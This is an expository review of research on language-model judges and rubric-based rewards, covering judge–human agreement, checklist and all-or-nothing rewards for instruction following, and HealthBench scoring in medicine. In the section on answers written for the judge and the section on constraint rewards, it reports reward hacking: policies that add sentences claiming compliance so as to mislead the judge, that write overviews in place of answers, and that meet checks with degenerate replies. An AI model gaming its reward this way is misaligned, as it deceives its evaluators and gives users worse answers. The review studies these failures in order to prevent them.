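Sometimes a criterion is clearly worded, but applying it depends on a convention. For example, a teacher who grades grammar on five levels has usually learned what a typical level 4 essay looks like, while a judge given only the level descriptions lacks that reference point.

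Rao and Callison-Burch found signs of this. They tested three inexpensive language models and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation, on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human ratings. All five models received the same criteria without examples, whereas the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions.

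Human and model ratings differed most on essays by learners of English. People chose one of the top two levels in 36.3% of their ratings, while the three language models and a decision model called Jev each did so in at most 4.2%. The models' verdicts matched the human level in 13–30% of cases, compared with 51.4% for a human rater scored against the other raters. The top level for grammar describes native-like language. A judge that takes this literally would rarely award it to a learner, while a rater who reads many learners' essays might give it to the best ones.

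Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and one result counts against it. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had the same criteria and matched the human level in 51.0% of cases. The labels also depend on rounding, because nearly half of the average ratings fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Against these labels, one version of the Decider looks almost half a level too strict, but if the averages are rounded down, its bias disappears. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by giving the judges sample essays for each level.

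On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. They also shared mistakes. On a selected set of 84 wrong verdicts about which Jev was especially confident, the language models repeated its answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, however, because the human raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated.

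### When judges agree with each other

Teams often treat agreement among several judges as a sign that the scores are reliable. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on answers in Indian languages. The more informative of its two datasets has 1,182 answers about daily life, health and finance in eight languages. Three people rated each answer separately, so the researchers could compare judges with people and people with one another. Five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, served as judges.

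Everyone rated three qualities. Mukherjee and colleagues classify task quality, which depends on the task's verifiable requirements, as objective and the other two as subjective. The figures are average correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Quality | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Absence of hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
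| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |

On task quality, judges agreed with people 88% as much as two people agreed with each other. The figure was 66% for hallucinations and 58% for linguistic acceptability, even though the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did. Agreement among judges therefore didn't show that they were measuring what people measured.

The contrast between objective and subjective qualities needs some care because it rests on only one objective quality and could come from something particular to it. Judges agreed with each other more than with people on all three qualities, and the difference was as large on task quality (0.112) as on hallucinations (0.110). The qualities differed in how close the judges came to human agreement. Whether an answer contains invented facts also depends on knowledge more than taste, so the results may partly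 reflect what the judges know about daily life in India.

The second dataset gave worse results. On health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, 14 judges had an average correlation of 0.180 with each other and 0.093 with people across clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. But the dataset merges the ratings of 15 people into one, so we can't tell how well the people agreed with each other. In the first dataset, the amount by which judges agreed more with each other than with people varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

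Han and Kim tried writing clearer criteria for five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They identified the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite only those, sometimes adding examples of answers that pass and fail. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of parts chosen at random from the rest.

On news summaries, the targeted rewriting increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, rose by 0.069 from 0.577, ending 0.074 higher than with the randomly chosen parts. But agreement with human experts did not improve. The rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain remains possible but a large one is unlikely. On medical conversations and dialogue, no change in agreement, either among judges or with people, met the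 criteria set in advance.

The procedure explains much of this result. Judges often disagree about a phrase because it has more than one reasonable reading. The rewriting model had no access to human ratings, so its rewrites could move all the judges to one reading with no check on whether people had used it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar process in general terms. A word such as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a model that has to give a verdict settles on one meaning. People would normally debate the choice, and in institutions such as courts they could appeal it. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but its account fits a criterion such as "the ending is earned" well.

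### Judging fiction

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges share readers' preferences in creative writing. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories posted in answer to the same prompt on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. In each pair, one story had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. The team also balanced the pairs so that the longer story was the more popular one about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten general-purpose models, picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 58%. Reward models that the team trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

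Judges did much worse on WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models, in genres from poetry to advertising. The team removed texts with serious language errors, factual errors or clear failures to follow the prompt, so that the remaining differences would mostly be matters of taste. Fourteen general-purpose models agreed with the human preference in 53.9% of pairs on average, barely above chance. The best reached 68.7% on the English pairs.

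A small model built to reason about preferences scored 81.8% in English, so the human choices follow some predictable pattern. Length may be part of that pattern, since the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the benchmark is supposed to match texts for length.

The judges' errors were also systematic. On English screenplays, 13 of the 14 general-purpose models scored below 50%, so they tended to choose the script that people liked less. Judging by the percentages, this genre has only about 23 pairs, but the pattern resembles the shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found. Some teams use pairwise comparison for creative writing, but it can't remove such errors by itself, since both benchmarks already ask for a choice between two texts.

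Agreement between readers is harder to assess, because neither team reports how often two readers choose the same text. WritingPreferenceBench kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. The first condition is weak, because three people who each pick one of two texts always produce a majority.

Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the best LitBench reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people compared each pair, and they preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is a small margin for the best and worst of 64 stories. The reward model may be poor at judging machine-written stories, or readers may not agree on which story is better. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein,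 Russo and colleagues (2025) also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

Agreement also depends on who is reading. Fein and colleagues cite 1982 work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert readers agreed closely when ranking poetry and prose. In Park and Han's Korean essay study, three readers agreed only weakly about creativity. The LitBench reward model, trained on Reddit votes, scored between 47% and 67% on five other benchmarks of writing preferences, so one community's taste transferred poorly.

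### What averaging can recover

Low agreement between people limits how well any judge can appear to do, and how much a reward can learn from human ratings. In a simple model, each person's rating is a quality that everyone perceives plus an independent personal deviation. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's ratings. A perfect judge of the shared quality would have a correlation of √ρ with one person, and with the average of n people

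√( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

For linguistic acceptability in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, ρ is 0.357. The perfect judge's scores would therefore have a correlation of only 0.60 with one person's ratings, but 0.79 with the average of three people's ratings and 0.92 with the average of ten. Under these assumptions, averaging the ratings of enough people can recover the shared quality almost completely.

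Under the same model, human noise alone doesn't explain the judges' shortfall. Dividing the correlation between a judge and a person by √ρ removes the effect of personal deviations. The result is about 0.61 for task quality, 0.40 for hallucinations and 0.35 for linguistic acceptability, still far below 1.

Choices between two stories work in a similar way. Suppose one story is better by general taste, but each reader picks it only 60% of the time. Two readers then agree 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The majority of three readers picks the better story 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven 75%. If a benchmark took its labels from the majority vote of three such readers, a judge that always picked the better story would score only 65%. This may be one reason why judges do better on LitBench, where each label reflects many votes, than on WritingPreferenceBench.

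Mukherjee and colleagues suggest measuring human disagreement before running any judge. Their measure, the participation ratio, is (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²), where λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are the squared singular values of the matrix of ratings, which give the amount of variation along each independent direction. The ratio runs from 1, when three raters always vary together, to 3, when their ratings are unrelated. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the two subjective qualities. If the three raters have equal spread and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula reduces to 3 / (1 + 2ρ²), which gives almost the same values. The ordinary correlation between raters would therefore be about as useful a warning of disagreement.

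Averaging ratings can't produce a common standard if the raters don't share one. If half of readers consistently love an ambiguous ending and the other half consistently dislike it, asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of the middling average. A reward based on this average would score the ending about the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent, and lower than a safe ending that most readers mildly like. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that all the raters share, such as a preference for longer texts.

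Shared bias is the main obstacle when the raters are language models. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely the average ratings of several judges match the average ratings of two people, using a third person's ratings for comparison. They express each correlation r as an angle, arccos |r|. The angles are converted back to approximate correlations in the table.

| Compared with the average of two people | Task quality | Hallucinations | Linguistic acceptability |
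|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average of five judges | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited number of similar judges (extrapolated) | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| One more person | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging judges' scores helps considerably. On task quality, the average of even two judges matched other people's ratings better than one more person did. On the other two qualities, the improvement levels off just below the result for one person, though that limit is extrapolated from five judges, and for hallucinations the remaining gap is too small to mean much. One person is also a modest standard, since the average of several people would match the others better still. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little more, because they would repeat the errors they share.

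## Instruction following

Instruction following is the most favorable case for rubric-based rewards. When a user asks for a friendly, 200-word product description that doesn't mention the price, the request already contains most of the rubric. A program can count the words, and a judge can check the rest without expert knowledge, although Pan and colleagues found that judges still get many disputed constraints wrong. The usual tests also measure almost exactly what the reward measures, which is whether the answer meets the stated requirements.

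*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides an instruction into the request, which is the task itself, and the constraints, which are conditions on the answer. In the example, the request is to describe the product. An answer could meet the constraints, with 200 friendly words and no price, without explaining what the product does.

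Several tests come up repeatedly in this research. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give most of the details in the table.

| Test | Contents | How it scores answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts with constraints such as word counts and forbidden characters | Programs |
| IFBench | 300 prompts with a wider range of such constraints | Programs |
| FollowBench | Prompts at five levels, with more constraints at each level | Mostly a judge |
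| InFoBench | 500 prompts, each with a list of yes-or-no questions | A judge |
| MultiChallenge | 273 conversations of several turns | A judge with human-written criteria |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 prompts, most of them at the end of a long conversation | A judge with expert rubrics |

### Checklists written from failures

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each instruction, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters wrote candidate answers of varying quality. A model with 72 billion parameters then listed the ways an answer could fail, phrased them as yes-or-no criteria and gave each a weight from 0 to 100. Deriving the criteria from the instruction alone is simpler, but the resulting list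 may do little more than repeat the instruction. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the team preferred the checklist written from failures 56% of the time and the simpler one 38%.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each criterion from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check a criterion exactly, the team averaged the model's average score with the program's result, which was either 0 or 100.

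One of the team's examples shows why having both is useful. A user wanted "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish, and one criterion was that the text be in Spanish. The program gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. The judge, using the checklist, gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. Without a checklist, the same judge gave both answers 100.

A weighted average of the criteria then produced one score per answer. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't sample new answers during training. For each fixed pair, it minimizes

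−log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊) / π₀(y₊) ) − log( π(y₋) / π₀(y₋) ) ] )

where y₊ is the higher-scoring answer and y₋ the other, π and π₀ are their probabilities under the policy and the untrained model, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the policy comes to favor the better answer more strongly than the untrained model did. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a pair scored 90 and 85 counts as much as a pair scored 90 and 20.

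The team trained the same model on the same instructions with other sources of preferences, including two leading reward models. In the table, the IFEval figure averages four accuracy measures, and the FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet every constraint.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
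| Skywork reward model | about 76 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method that improved results on every benchmark. The Skywork reward model did much better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard, but it made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use no checklist, so they give some independent evidence about general quality. Adjusting for style increased the gain from checklists on Arena-Hard from 3.3 to 5.6 points. Adjusting for length reduced the gain on AlpacaEval from 2.7 points to 0.9, which is close to zero.

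The reward models were better than checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the chat portion of a standard test, ArmoRM was right 96.9% of the time and the checklist score 90.0%. But training with the more accurate judge didn't produce a model that followed instructions better.

Training with checklists also required a reasonably capable starting model. For the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but imitating the WildChat answers raised it to 55.8. Judging took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per criterion instead of 25 cut that time by more than half, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

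### Which constraints improved

If rubrics helped only with objective requirements, the gains should be largest for format. FollowBench sorts its constraints by type, so gains on format can be compared with gains on other constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues also tested versions of the reward that used only programs or only the judge.

| Reward | Content | Format | Style | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
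| None (untrained model) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 |
| Programs only | 59.2 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Judge only | 55.2 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 |
| Judge and programs | 66.4 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 |

With the full method, content gained the most, at 6.4 points. Content constraints limit what an answer may cover, for example by asking it to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Style gained only 3.4 points, but it had little room to improve. Training removed about a quarter of style failures, compared with a sixth of content failures and a tenth of format failures. Format, the most mechanical type of constraint, did not improve the most by either measure.

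Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction, while other rewards may let it attend to only part. The results by level give this some support. With a single constraint, success rose by only 1.2 points. At the fifth level, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 54.4% to 61.8%, while the share of individual constraints met rose only from 79.0% to 81.0%. One would expect this pattern if training mostly fixed answers that had missed one or two details.

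Other results fit that explanation less well. Checklists derived from the instruction alone also cover the whole instruction, so they should have worked about as well. They did on InFoBench, where the score reached 84.3, but the score reached only 72.8 on FollowBench and fell from 72.5 to 69.5 on the strictest IFEval measure. Information about how answers actually fail seems to have added a benefit beyond that of covering the whole instruction.

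The content result is also fragile. It appeared only when the judge and the programs were used together, and training with either one alone produced scores below the untrained model's. It is hard to explain why programs that check punctuation and keywords would add 11 points on content. The percentages suggest that the category contains about 125 answers, so the whole gain amounts to eight answers. This evidence is enough to reject the idea that only format benefits, but it doesn't establish that content benefits most.

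### All the criteria or none

Viswanathan and colleagues gave partial credit, so an answer could earn a fairly high score while breaking one constraint. RIFL, a training method from He and colleagues at Meta, instead gives a reward of 1 to an answer that meets every criterion and 0 to any other. They released RIFL and the AdvancedIF benchmark together in November 2025 and presented both at the ACL conference in July 2026.

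Experts wrote the benchmark's prompts and rubrics, and the team kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Of the 1,645 prompts, 402 are single requests with at least six instructions, 736 depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, and 507 test whether the model follows a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. An answer passes only if the judge, o3-mini, finds that it meets every criterion. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate in the original tests, 77.9%.

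Training needed more rubrics than experts could write, so the team fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, on several thousand expert rubrics and had it write the rest. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score against expert rubrics from 0.639 to 0.790. F1 combines the share of the model's criteria that the experts also wrote with the share of the experts' criteria that the model found.

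Another copy of Maverick was trained as the judge, first to imitate experts' verdicts and explanations, then on new cases with a reward for agreeing with the experts. That reward is itself verifiable, since each expert verdict is a known answer. The judge's agreement with people, again measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

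The team then trained Maverick as the policy with three versions of the reward.

| Reward | Single requests | Earlier instructions | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward raised scores by 6.7 points on average. The gain is unlikely to come only from quirks of the training judge, because the evaluation used a different judge, prompts new to the policy, and criteria written by experts. Scores rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge and from 89.9 to 90.0 on IFEval, where the model was already near the top. He et al. report no rubric-free comparison.

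The comparison of rewards is less clear than it looks from the averages. Partial credit was 8 points better than all-or-nothing on earlier instructions, but on single requests it left the model 10.9 points worse than before training. No obvious mechanism explains these opposite results. The team also lists an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but the three scores for that reward average 52.8, which would put it last.

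He and colleagues give two reasons why all-or-nothing rewards do better. These rewards match the way AdvancedIF scores answers, and partial credit may let more of the judge's errors into the reward. The first reason is certainly true, but the second is doubtful, because an all-or-nothing reward depends on every verdict being right. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a prompt with seven criteria earns its reward only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷).

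The stricter reward can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from, because under GRPO a policy learns only from groups of answers that include both passes and failures. If the policy meets each of k criteria independently with probability p, an answer meets all of them and passes with probability q = pᵏ. A group of eight answers then includes both passes and failures with probability 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸.

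| Chance of meeting each criterion | Mixed groups, 7 criteria | Mixed groups, 19 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 69% |
| 70% | 50% | 1% |

All-or-nothing scoring therefore suits a fairly strong model and a short rubric. With a weak model and a long rubric, all eight responses would fail in nearly every group.

Later experiments mostly favor the stricter, all-or-nothing reward on rubrics of moderate length. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compares it with partial credit on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks, and all-or-nothing scored higher in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Both rewards raised AdvancedIF scores by only 1.4 to 3.0 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, training with partial credit became unstable and the IFEval score fell from 70.6 to 68.2, whereas all-or-nothing raised it to 76.2. The paper's proposed explanation is that two very different answers can earn the same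 partial score by meeting different criteria, which makes the training signal ambiguous.

The main proposal in *Rubrics to Tokens* is to focus the reward on the tokens that determine whether an answer meets each constraint. A separate model estimates which tokens these are, so when an answer uses the forbidden word "ride", the penalty falls mainly on that word. Adding this to the all-or-nothing reward raised AdvancedIF scores by another 0.2, 0.4 and 2.7 points for the three models. It required 8.5% more computation in the one run where the team measured it.

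Developers have also adopted the stricter reward in full training recipes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared all three versions and found that the all-or-nothing reward led to complete successes most often. The model's IFBench score rose by 24.7% during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes the same reward for prompts with two to six constraints, few enough that complete successes should not be too rare.

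### Answers written for the judge

Clear criteria didn't prevent reward hacking. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview can touch on every checklist item without completing the task. In response, the team added a universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the answer to address the request directly, avoid excessive or off-topic material, and suit the context in tone. The team doesn't report how often overviews appeared before or after the change.

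He et al. found that the policy added sentences addressed to the judge, claiming that the answer followed all the instructions, which misled the judge into giving high scores. They added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

In one example, a teacher wanted number jokes for a kindergarten class. With the two criteria, the policy wrote five jokes. Without them, it also added a note after each joke on the requirements it met, announced a revision and printed the whole set again. These additions are of no use to the children, but they would give a judge plenty of evidence that the jokes mention numbers and vegetables.

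Training the judge helped too. When a user asked for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks, the policy trained with an ordinary judge wrote one, counted its exclamation marks within the response and rewrote it several times. The policy trained with the specialized judge wrote a single clean invitation, though it had ten exclamation marks.

He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and give no counts. Both teams also wrote their safeguards after seeing the fault. A general criterion against padding or self-praise is easy to add, but it can't cover every trick.

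### Small sets of expert prompts

The checklist study used 130,000 prompts, while *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used about 900 to train a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering. Each prompt had 10 to 40 criteria written by experts, with a median of 19. With that many criteria, an all-or-nothing reward would rarely have been informative for such a small model. The team instead used the share of criteria met as the reward.

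The experts, who worked for the data company Surge AI, first read several models' answers and restated what the user wanted. This step matters when the literal request is misleading. For example, one user asks for help with Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish, and a rubric based on the request alone would reward beginner vocabulary lists. The experts also tested each criterion on the judge. They graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. A criterion requiring a poem to avoid alliteration failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the experts rewrote it to specify repeated initial consonant sounds on stressed syllables.

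On new prompts from the same set, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, nearly matching the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger without this training. Scores also rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. The largest gain was in remembering instructions over several turns, from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was a single request. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill within one request as across several turns, but they have not tested this directly. All the figures come from one training run.

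Surge AI also supplied the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, as He and colleagues acknowledge, although Mehta and colleagues present it as an independent test. MultiChallenge comes from a different group, so it is better evidence of transfer. To check for reward hacking, the team inspected a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality.

Much stronger models also have room to improve on such long rubrics. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of meeting every criterion on the 75 public prompts, at 40.4%. If criteria were independent, this would correspond to meeting each one about 95% of the time. The firm's researchers have also used expert rubrics to train GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, in a simulated customer-support company. It improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks and from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate test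 of retail customer service. These tasks involve using software tools as well as following instructions.

A smaller experiment had much less certain results. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 of AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash checking each criterion separately. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698. On 81 other prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795 halfway through training, then later fell to 0.629.

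The policy became worse even at earning its own reward, unlike in ordinary reward hacking, where the score keeps rising while quality falls. Answers became shorter up to the third pass, then nearly doubled in length by the fifth, and the policy's word choices became less varied. The cause is not clear from the data. The run showed that training can go on too long, and all the judging cost only about $12.

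Even the gain at the peak is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts they used to measure the improvement, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. The number of answers that met every criterion had risen from 21 to 30 under the first judge but rose only from 25 to 26 under the second. On IFEval, scores improved or stayed level for eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

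### Meeting the constraints and neglecting the request

In instruction following, the clearest harm comes from the most objective rewards, where a program checks whether the answer meets a constraint. In a study by Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one question received an average quality rating of 9.33 out of 10 from three strong judge models. When the question also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the program's check but was rated 2.00. Among the frontier models in the study, those that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers.

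This pattern alone does not show that training is responsible, but Yoon and colleagues also compared public checkpoints of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. Because that training included other tasks, the team also trained three models of its own, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only constraints checked by a program. It trained two of them both with and without reasoning, for five configurations in all.

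Constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9% on average, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on the ten-point scale. Quality fell in every configuration. It dropped by 2.05 points where training had turned a failed check into a pass, and by 1.26 even where the untrained model had already passed, so the difficulty of satisfying the constraints doesn't fully explain the decline. The smallest model's average answer length fell from 485 tokens to 152. The trained models also did worse on most measures from three benchmarks whose rubrics assess how well answers meet the request as well as the constraints, improving in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

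Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. Then

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer maximizes log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x). In the reward, the programs stand in for the first term, which measures whether the answer meets the constraints, but the reward omits the second term, which measures how plausible the text is as an answer to the request.

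Rewarding that plausibility directly did not fix the problem. The reward was the average log-probability per token that the untrained model assigns to the answer given only the request, and repetitive text scores well on it because it is highly predictable. The smallest model's answers grew to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

The team's method, CALIF, sets limits on plausibility instead. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The plausibility of these two answers gives the lower and upper limits. During training, an answer between the limits receives its program score, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit receives only the program score, and one above the upper limit receives nothing.

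| Training | Constraints met on IFBench | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained models) | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Programs only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved answer quality but kept less than half of the improvement in constraints met. It also beat the untrained models on 40 of the 45 rubric-based comparisons. Models trained with the plain program reward had evidently met some of the extra constraints by giving worse answers. IFBench's programs do not check answer quality, so the IFBench gain in the *Beam Model Technical Report* does not show whether the answers got better or worse.

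Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their work on QUBRIC. Training on program-checked constraints raised IFEval to 89.4 but lowered performance on ArenaHard. Their own rubric training had the reverse effect. A related conflict can arise when developers train one model on both strict constraints and creative tasks.

A judge can also supply the missing part of the reward. Yoon and colleagues gave the bonus to answers that a judge rated above average for quality. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.43 for quality and met 26.9% of constraints, compared with 5.23 and 29.8% under CALIF. The judge's rating of the whole answer is much less exact than a program's count of the numbers in it, but it rewarded the policy for continuing to answer the question.

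## Medicine

Medicine looked like an ideal subject for rubric-based rewards. Many of its facts are settled, so a criterion can specify the right dose or warning sign, and doctors can say what a good answer needs. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called scoring each answer against physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations".

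Training on medical rubrics raises scores, sometimes by a large margin. But a long answer can gain points for everything it gets right and lose few for what it gets wrong, even though one wrong sentence may matter more to a patient than ten correct ones. The score can therefore rise while the advice gets worse.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians in 60 countries. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 unique criteria across seven themes, which include emergency referrals, global health and seeking missing context.

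Each criterion has positive or negative points. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points. An answer that earns 12 of 20 available points and incurs a 5-point penalty scores (12 − 5) / 20, or 35%. OpenAI also published the subsets HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that several physicians validated.

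GPT-4.1 is the standard judge. *Health-SCORE* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's test of this judge on 60,896 examples with physicians' verdicts. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes, and it never ranked in the bottom third. So it can apply a given criterion about as reliably as a doctor, but the test does not measure whether the criteria include everything that matters.

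Doctors often disagree about which answer is better overall. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three preferred the same answer for 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. A physician agreed with the ordinary users who had originally rated the answers 60–64% of the time. A reward based on physicians' preferences would therefore train a model differently from one based on users' preferences, but it would still reflect a good deal of disagreement among physicians.

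### The advantage of long answers

In April 2026, OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of conversations written by physicians, together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The benchmark covers consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*).

Both benchmarks can favor long answers, because every extra statement is another chance to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI now adjusts for this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the formula is

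adjusted score = score − b × (length − 2,000) / 500

where length is in characters and b is the penalty for each additional 500 characters. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI estimated b by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity.

| Benchmark | Penalty b | GPT-5.5 Instant, raw and adjusted | GPT-5.6 Sol, raw and adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 50.9, 51.4 | 52.1, 55.0 |
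| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 21.3, 22.9 | 27.1, 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.6, 94.7 | 95.3, 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 40.7, 38.4 | 56.6, 54.0 |

Adjusting for answer length can change the size of a gain considerably. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on HealthBench was 1.2 points before adjustment and 3.6 after, so two thirds of the adjusted gain came from writing shorter answers. The formula also applies the same penalty to useful detail as to padding.

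Scores on HealthBench Consensus hardly depend on response length, but the benchmark leaves little room for improvement because all the models OpenAI compared scored between 94 and 96.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

If rubrics reward length, training should produce longer answers. The study by Mahmoud and colleagues shows that answers can change in other ways too, and it separates the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

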